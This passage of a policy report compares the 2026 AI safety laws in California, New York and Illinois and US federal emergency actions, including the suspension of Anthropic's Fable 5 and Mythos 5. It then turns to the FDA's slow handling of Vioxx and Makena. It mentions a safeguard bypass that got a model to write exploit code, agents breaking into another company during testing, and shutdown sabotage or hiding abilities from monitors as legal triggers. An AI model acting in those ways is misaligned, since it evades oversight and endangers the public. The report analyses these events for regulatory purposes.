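OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also denies obstructing the investigation and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

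Even if California wins, a lawsuit is a slow way to require a safeguard. Bonta filed four months after the attack, and with no state standard to consult, a judge would have to decide what safe testing involves.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closest to banning dangerous releases. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

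Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to internal records could check whether a safeguard existed, while the Midas Project had to infer this from what OpenAI had published. But a company could release several models between audits. The audits would then mainly deter violations, and only if their findings led to penalties.

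*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes all of them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in bills from other states, including Michigan. Neither SB 53 nor the amended New York law bans the release of a model that its developer judges too dangerous. Under SB 53, a release is unlawful only if it breaks a commitment in the developer's own framework, so developers that write stricter frameworks face stricter legal duties.

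### The case for disclosure

Bailey supports mandated transparency as a starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with changes in AI. A duty to disclose and follow a framework still applies when the tests change.

Singer and colleagues make a related argument in their Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53. Acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, and waiting may leave the public exposed, but disclosure can produce evidence for better rules in the meantime. They treat SB 53 as a first step and say California will need stronger ways to evaluate models and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives SB 53 reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

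The study says California must decide early, among other things, how much detail to require in a framework. A company that promises 500 hours of outside attacks on its filters and carries out 300 has broken SB 53. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", the same 300 hours would probably have complied, even though the public would be no safer. The law therefore gives company lawyers a reason to remove numbers from frameworks, which were often vague even before SB 53.

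Customers, journalists and researchers can compare published frameworks, and a vague one may embarrass the company that wrote it, which gives companies some reason to be specific. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company has done what it promised. SB 53 requires reports to public agencies and protects employees who talk to those agencies, but it doesn't give any agency the power to test a model. Verification therefore still depends heavily on whistleblowers and on the attorney general's ordinary powers to investigate.

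In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would apply to every covered developer, whatever its framework promised.

### California's plan for state standards

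In September Newsom signed two laws that begin to address the lack of outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. He also asked a panel of four outside experts and two state agencies to propose changes to the state's safety laws, including a shutdown requirement like the one in the bill he vetoed.

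The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The governor's announcement, published by Random Length News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

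According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they could shut those systems down. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

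| | SB 53 now | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | The company's own framework | A baseline set by the state |
| Outside testing | The company describes its approach | Mandatory at every stage |
| Choice of auditor | The company | The state might assign auditors |
| Emergency action | No power to order a shutdown | The state could order one |
| AI that automates AI research | The company assesses catastrophic risks from internal use | Disclosure of computing power, and possible limits |

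The proposals address several weaknesses in SB 53. A state baseline would prevent a company from protecting itself by promising little, or from lowering the standard by editing its framework. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about being hired again.

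The case against mandatory standards is strongest for capabilities that are hard to measure, such as recursive self-improvement. To limit it, California would have to decide how much automation is too much. It was already hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold for faster research, and under a legal cap, courts would have to settle such questions. A badly chosen baseline could also make companies spend money on uninformative tests, and California would need specialists to keep the baseline up to date.

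These difficulties affect some standards more than others. Even without a precise theory of AI risk, California could require companies to monitor every test in which an agent can reach the internet, keep searchable records and have a working way to shut a model down. After the break-ins of 2026, there is a good case for making these measures compulsory now and letting companies set their own capability thresholds until the tests improve. The state could still require each company to give a number for each threshold, explain it and publish any change before relying on it.

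The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is leaving office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them.

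## Emergency action by the US federal government

The federal government has already used the kind of shutdown power that California's advisers want for their state. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models released three days earlier, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Congress had passed no law for such a case, so the government used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

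### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable, which has strong safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

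The government learned of Amazon's report, and its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nineteen days offline.

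The government explained little of this in public, and much of what is known comes from Anthropic or the press.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A trusted partner found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos | The government, as relayed by Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* |
| The partner was Amazon | CNN's reporting, which Anthropic later confirmed |
| The order gave no details of the security concern, and officials described their evidence only verbally | Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) |
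| The weakness was minor, and other models shared it | Anthropic, citing its own tests |
| Government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic |
| The models no longer need an export licence, and Anthropic has accepted conditions | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters |

Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes the conditions, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The commitment therefore extends beyond the two models the order covered. As quoted, the conditions contain no deadlines or measurable requirements, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken them.

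Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests.

### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer.

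Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that the weakness was minor. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

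The company that ran these tests had the most to gain from the result, and the government has published no tests of its own. The comparison also covers only the examples in Amazon's report, so it can't show what a more determined attacker could have done with the same method. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, but that the method exposed none of those special abilities. Still, an official reading Amazon's report on 12 June, before anyone had run the comparison, could reasonably have been worried.

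Suppose that each day of suspension causes 1 unit of harm, and that each day a seriously flawed model stays on sale causes 20 units of expected harm. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious flaw is above 5%. An official who put the chance at 10% on the first evening would be right to suspend the model. If comparing it with other models then lowered the estimate to 2%, the official should lift the order at once. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an emergency order can rest on thin evidence only if someone has to reconsider it within days.

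On the public evidence, a brief suspension was defensible, but nineteen days is harder to justify. During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government may have wanted this fix before it let Fable return. But if its testers thought the old safeguards, like the new ones, were extraordinarily strong, their verdict doesn't explain why the model became acceptable between 12 June and 30 June.

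### Fast enforcement, weak procedure

The order went through all five links of the loop, in less than three weeks.

| Link | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Amazon's researchers reported a bypass | A published, independent check of how serious it was |
| Declare | The government decided that the bypass justified restricting both models | A published threshold |
| Mitigate | Anthropic disabled the models and trained a new classifier | A statement of which safeguards would be enough |
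| Verify | Government staff tested the old and new safeguards | A public report of the results |
| Enforce | The order took effect immediately | Written evidence that Anthropic could challenge, and a test for lifting the order |

Enforcement, which is usually missing, was the strongest part of the US action. The government got two models taken offline on the day it acted, whereas the European Commission spent its first four months with enforcement powers asking companies questions. The order also shows that a government can make a leading developer withdraw a product used by a very large number of people.

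Anthropic, however, had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. It could not predict what would end the suspension, and other developers could not tell whether a similar flaw would get their own models suspended. Companies can't prepare safeguards before reaching a threshold if they don't know where it is.

Export law is also a poor fit for a danger that anyone with an account can cause. The order's literal terms would have left Fable available to an American attacker. Anthropic suspended access for everyone only because it couldn't separate foreigners from other users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If developers build those controls, the next order of this kind may leave a flawed model available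 to US citizens in the country.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June the White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied. The limits lasted for twelve days after launch, according to aicentral's *Thinking Outside the Box*.

Anthropic's models were still offline when the White House made its request, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing could harm its business. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

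That objection has some merit. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's process in early August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Approved companies can use a powerful model before their competitors, while smaller firms and independent researchers have no way to apply.

The limits gave defenders a little time to prepare before the model reached the public, but could not restrict OpenAI's own use of it, which played a part in the Hugging Face attack that July.

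### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had ordered a more regular process ten days before the Fable suspension, but it was not yet operating. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models".

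Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

A bad result therefore triggers no action under the order itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could also miss models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order's tests cover cyber capabilities, so the ability to coach a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

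In practice the review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. After June, any developer that declines a review knows the government might use export controls.

The government finished the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep it secret.

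#### Secret tests and public triggers

There is a good security case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Publishing detailed tasks could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA fears most and perhaps what it can do itself. Developers could also train a model on published tasks or tune it to score just below the threshold. Officials also shouldn't describe a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

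The government could do all of this with a public threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified but cites the export rules for encryption, under which the government for decades published the key lengths that triggered controls and kept its assessment methods secret. In an AI rule, the government could likewise name the capabilities that lead to a review, such as certain automated cyberattacks, and keep the tests classified.

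The analogy is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, while a public description of a cyber capability would probably need words like OpenAI's "hardened" and "many", whose meaning can be disputed. But even a vague public threshold is more useful to a developer than no public threshold, because the developer can ask for a ruling before it finishes training the model.

De Mooy also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, annual statistics on reviews, and a fixed time limit for each review. When the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by doing nothing. It would also allow a dangerous model to be released if the testers were too slow, so the agency responsible needs enough staff to finish reviews on time.

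The main civilian testing centre is not well staffed. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's centre, which had tested Fable's safeguards, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said that officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that politics could shape its findings, and outsiders would struggle to tell without published results.

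The administration's next step also relied on companies' consent. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable, so the government would need another law to stop a company that ignored it.

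### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would create a dedicated shutdown power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable case, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

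The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
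| What must they always be able to do? | Stop the system running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down |
| What allows an emergency order? | Sabotage of a shutdown; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage; a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitors; loss of control |
| What can the Secretary order? | Any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown |
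| How can a company object? | It can petition the Secretary within 48 hours and ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day for most violations, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including an order |

The Secretary has five days to answer a petition, and an unanswered petition counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, and the government must check that the company has complied. These provisions would have given Anthropic a clearer way to appeal. But the bill sets no maximum length for an order and no test for ending one, and these omissions were two of the main faults in June.

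The bill also probably wouldn't have authorised the Fable order. The Secretary can act only after deciding that an incident on the bill's list has occurred. Amazon's researchers had found a flaw in a safeguard, and there is no public sign that the model had escaped control or caused any damage. The bill might not cover the Hugging Face case either, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company, but OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was part of an evaluation. The sponsors' claim that the bill addresses both cases is therefore doubtful for emergency orders.

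The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum level of harm. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over a trivial mistake but leaves the Secretary a great deal of discretion. It would be better to require a minimum level of harm and add a separate power to act on strong evidence that a model has crossed a published capability threshold. Without that power, laboratory evidence that a model could guide someone through making a weapon would not justify an order until something had gone wrong.

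The penalties would deter small companies more than large ones. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $20 million a day would quickly ruin it. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that each day. One with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and could in principle pay the fine and keep running the model. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and for the largest developers that is probably the more serious threat.

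The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in committee when PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* recorded its status. In August Lieu said it needed to pass this year. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned proposal that circulated in November, would fill some of the gaps in Lieu's bill but is not itself a bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a separate set of principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October.

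The proposal would have federal agencies and national laboratories agree on a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. It would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

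A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own threshold, but six months is very little time to write one. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which an inspector can measure. Nobody can yet measure a model's ability to help with a weapon nearly as well, and the early levels would therefore have to rely on judgement and change as tests improved.

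Teams of federal examiners would also work inside the companies developing the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development instead of waiting for an incident. Unlike the METR staff at Anthropic, they would answer to the government. The proposal limits their work to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions.

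The proposal is less clear about what an examiner could do if a company refused to add a safeguard. It promises "real consequences", but its detailed section on accountability is about AI for military and intelligence work. Contractors doing that work would have to disclose known risks and could face civil liability and penalties for concealing them. The proposal doesn't specify who could halt an ordinary commercial release.

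| | Duty stated in advance | Right to evidence | Power to give orders | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | No published AI threshold | Anthropic cooperated during talks | Yes | Yes, under export law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Secret criteria | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, for shutdown ability and incidents | Subpoenas and inspections | Yes, after an incident | Up to $20 million a day |
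| November framework | Yes, through hazard levels | Resident examiners | Not specified | Specified mainly for defence work |

Lawmakers could combine the last two. The hazard scale would set the threshold, the examiners would provide the evidence, and an amended version of Lieu's bill would let the government act on that evidence before an incident. The combined law would still need a deadline for reviewing each order and a stated test for lifting it.

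Anthropic supports such a power, despite its experience in June. It said then that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with mandatory thresholds, independent tests and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the company has a commercial reason to want it. Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's proposal would not go far enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

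Any such law will probably have to wait for the next Congress. Democrats take control of the Senate in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that their leaders promise comprehensive legislation but haven't agreed on whether a new committee should handle it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, opposes a new committee but says members of both parties are already discussing AI for next year and hopes they can agree on catastrophic risk.

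## Medicines: signals without the power to compel a response

A regulator with the power to block unsafe AI models may still be unable to act quickly on dangers discovered after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to keep unsafe medicines off the market since 1938. Yet in two cases it had serious evidence against a drug for about four years before sales ended. With the painkiller Vioxx, the FDA could not order the warning it wanted. With Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, it could order the drug off the market, but the procedure took 30 months.

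### From a trial to a withdrawal

A company must show in clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. If the evidence falls short, the FDA withholds approval. But trials are small compared with the number of people who will eventually take the drug. About 5,000 patients took Vioxx before its approval. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in a group that size.

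The FDA therefore keeps collecting evidence after approval. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and the agency can seek further studies, a label change or withdrawal of the drug's approval. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) gives an example of this working well. Reports of inflamed heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and a new dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

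Such reports work best when the illness is unusual. Inflamed heart muscle is rare in teenage boys, so a cluster of cases stands out. But heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so no single report could have shown that Vioxx had caused one. Researchers had to compare people who used Vioxx with similar people who didn't.

### Vioxx

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller whose main attraction was that it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older ones. Merck, the manufacturer, then ran a trial called VIGOR to confirm this. It compared a high dose of Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen.

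Merck argued that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen protected the heart. Patients in serious pain could not go untreated, so the VIGOR trial had no placebo group and could not rule this out. But if Vioxx was harmless and the fivefold difference in heart attacks was accurate, naproxen must have prevented four in every five heart attacks. In 2002, another study found that naproxen had no effect on heart attack risk.

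Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, and an expert committee discussed them in February 2001. The FDA and Merck then negotiated over the label until April 2002, each rejecting many of the other's proposals, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. The FDA could not dictate the wording. It could start proceedings to withdraw the drug, but that was a drastic step while experts still disagreed about what VIGOR meant. Merck could therefore hold out for softer wording at little risk, and doctors got the new label 22 months after the FDA received the results.

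According to *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004), the label then gave the heart-attack figures from VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the high dose. It also included data from a trial in Alzheimer's patients, which had found no extra risk compared with a placebo after 14 months. Kweder was deputy director of the FDA office that approves new drugs.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, gave a very different account to the same Senate committee on the same day. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he said that the new information was not in the label's "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (Graham, 2004). If he is right, the FDA spent more than a year negotiating a safeguard that didn't work.

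The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. The safety board stopped the trial, and on 28 September 2004 Merck told the FDA that it was withdrawing the drug worldwide.

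By Kweder's own account, Merck had begun the long-term trials to find new uses for Vioxx, although she credited the FDA's vigilance in requiring them. The FDA made sure that the trials monitored patients' hearts and that Merck handed over the data. If Merck had not been looking for a new market, the evidence might have taken even longer to arrive.

#### The dispute inside the FDA

After VIGOR, Graham began a study of Vioxx with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. The study took nearly three years. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival drug, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on the low dose had 1.5 times.

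Graham concluded that nobody should take the high dose. He testified that managers threatened to stop him from presenting the study at a conference unless he changed that conclusion. Kweder said that colleagues had raised legitimate questions about Graham's methods and that he revised his conclusions voluntarily. The Senate testimony doesn't settle who was right.

The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, while Graham's office had no regulatory power and could only try to persuade its colleagues. He argued that the approving office tended to deny safety problems because they cast doubt on its own decision. An AI agency would have the same conflict of interest if the staff who cleared models for release also judged later incidents involving them.

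Graham also objected to the FDA's demand for 95% certainty before it accepted that a drug was dangerous. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella until the chance of rain reached 95%. The comparison is loose, because a statistical test at the 95% level doesn't give the probability that a drug is harmful. But he was right that harm and benefit shouldn't need the same standard of proof. A prominent warning is far less disruptive than a withdrawal, so weaker evidence should be enough to require a warning.

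#### How many people Vioxx harmed

Nobody can tell whether Vioxx caused a particular heart attack, so researchers estimate how many heart attacks its users would have had anyway and multiply that number by the increase in risk. Suppose the users would have had 10,000 heart attacks without the drug. Vioxx then caused 5,000 more if it multiplied their risk by 1.5, and 27,000 more if it multiplied their risk by 3.7.

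Graham's study led to an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, which he considered extremely conservative. When he applied the risk levels from VIGOR and APPROVe instead, he got between 88,000 and 139,000 cases, of which he thought 30–40% were probably fatal. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, put the total as high as 160,000, but he also counted strokes.

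Graham's highest figure is about five times his lowest, and much of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. A comparison with Celebrex understates the risk of Vioxx if Celebrex also raises the risk of heart attacks, while VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, overstates it if naproxen gives some protection. People in trials may also differ from ordinary patients in their underlying risk. The estimates cover the drug's whole time on the market, so they don't show how many people an earlier warning would have saved.

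### What Congress changed in 2007

In 2005 the FDA asked Congress for the power to dictate label changes, as Fox News reported. Congress granted it in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, along with a broader power to order studies.

| Action | When Merck sold Vioxx | Since the 2007 law |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safety warning to the label | The FDA had to negotiate | The FDA can order the change if talks fail |
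| Study a suspected danger after approval | The FDA could usually only ask | The FDA can require a study when there are signs of a serious risk |
| Restrict how doctors use a drug | Mostly by agreement with the company | The FDA can require a risk management programme |
| Withdraw approval | The FDA could do so after offering a hearing | The same |

Under the 2007 law, a company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it objects. Talks normally last up to 30 more days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. Under these deadlines, Merck would have had to accept a new label in about three months instead of fourteen, unless the FDA had extended the talks or Merck had appealed.

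Given Graham's evidence that the label didn't change prescribing, the power to order studies may matter more. With that power, the FDA could have required a trial designed to measure heart risk in February 2001. But Merck would first have had to recruit patients, and the difference in APPROVe took 18 months to emerge, so a clear answer would probably not have arrived before 2003. In the meantime, the FDA would still have needed to decide how freely doctors could prescribe Vioxx.

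### Makena

Vioxx had full approval, while Makena had *accelerated approval*. The FDA can grant this to a drug for a serious condition when early evidence suggests that the drug will probably help. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to show that patients do benefit.

The FDA approved Makena on these terms in February 2011 for women who had already had a premature birth. An early trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks of pregnancy, but it had not shown that the babies were healthier and was not designed to. The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the early trial. Its results, released in 2019, showed that Makena had no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on illness and death among the babies.

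The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval on 5 October 2020. The manufacturer, soon bought by Covis, asked for a hearing. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, reports that the FDA took more than ten months to grant it. Preparations, including disputes over documents and the choice of a suitable expert committee, took another fourteen months. The hearing lasted three days in October 2022, and the final decision came almost six months later.

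Covis accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that its participants, most of them outside the United States, had been at lower risk than the women in the early trial. It picked out 87 higher-risk women who seemed to have benefited and proposed keeping Makena on sale for similar patients while it ran a new trial. It also warned that Black women, who have a higher rate of premature birth, would lose a treatment, and that pharmacies might mix their own versions under weaker quality controls.

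The drug centre replied that Makena had shown no benefit in any group the researchers had specified before the confirmatory trial. Race had not changed the drug's effect in the early trial either. A benefit in a subgroup picked out afterwards is weak evidence, because anyone who divides 1,708 women in enough ways will find some group that did well by chance.

The committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit and 14–1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new study. Several members stressed that nobody had proved the drug ineffective, but they voted against it because a company has to show that its drug works and Covis could not. Shifting the burden of proof to AI developers would likewise let a regulator act against a model without first proving it dangerous.

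But Makena stayed on sale throughout the proceedings, so the burden of proof didn't limit sales until the end. The law also said only that the FDA "may" withdraw a drug that fails its confirmatory trial, so both sides could agree that the trial had failed and still argue about whether withdrawal was wise. Many doctors didn't wait for the outcome, and according to Covis, use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication.

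The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena on 6 April 2023. Fortune (2023) described this as the first time the agency had forced out a drug that it had approved on promising early data, since other manufacturers had withdrawn theirs voluntarily. In 2011, the FDA had also revoked the cancer drug Avastin's approval for breast cancer, but the drug stayed on sale for other uses. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the FDA took 207 days to review Makena's successful application and more than four times as long to withdraw the approval.

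#### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, too late to apply to Makena. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, according to the agency's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*. It can also set enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they don't pursue the trial diligently, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

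The law also replaced the old hearing with a simpler procedure. The company can meet the FDA commissioner or a delegate, appeal in writing and ask for an expert committee if none has already considered the question. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) describes the procedure's first use, against a blood cancer drug called Pepaxto. The confirmatory trial had failed, and patients on Pepaxto appeared to die sooner than those on the comparison drug. The FDA issued its final decision 231 days after its notice.

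That is much faster than 30 months, but the comparison overstates the reform's effect. An expert committee had voted 14–2 against Pepaxto about ten months before the notice, and the withdrawal took about 17 months from that vote. The law also sets no deadlines for the steps of the new procedure, so a withdrawal could take longer if the company fights harder or if no committee has reviewed the drug.

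### Studies that arrive late

Makena's trial at least produced a clear result, but other companies have kept their drugs on sale for years without finishing the required trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials in May 2022. Thirty-five of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and almost twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may well work, but their benefit had not been confirmed when the programmes paid for them.

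An earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, found that companies had satisfactorily completed only 64 of the 144 studies the FDA had requested for accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2008, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. Many of the others may not have been due yet.

The regulator can also cause the delay. A later GAO audit looked at about 1,400 studies that the FDA had required or requested between 2008 and 2013. According to RAPS, more than half of the FDA's reviews of company submissions were late. The Services Australia inbox that received OpenAI's email had the same problem on a smaller scale.

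More recent evidence is more favorable to companies. By the FDA's count, reported in RAPS, about 70% of required studies still open in the 2024 fiscal year were on schedule. *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports research in *JAMA Network Open* that found companies had completed their post-approval studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them. This is compatible with the inspector general's findings, because a study finished years late still counts as completed. Most companies eventually do the studies, but a regulator can't rely on getting the results in time to act on them.

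### What carries over to AI

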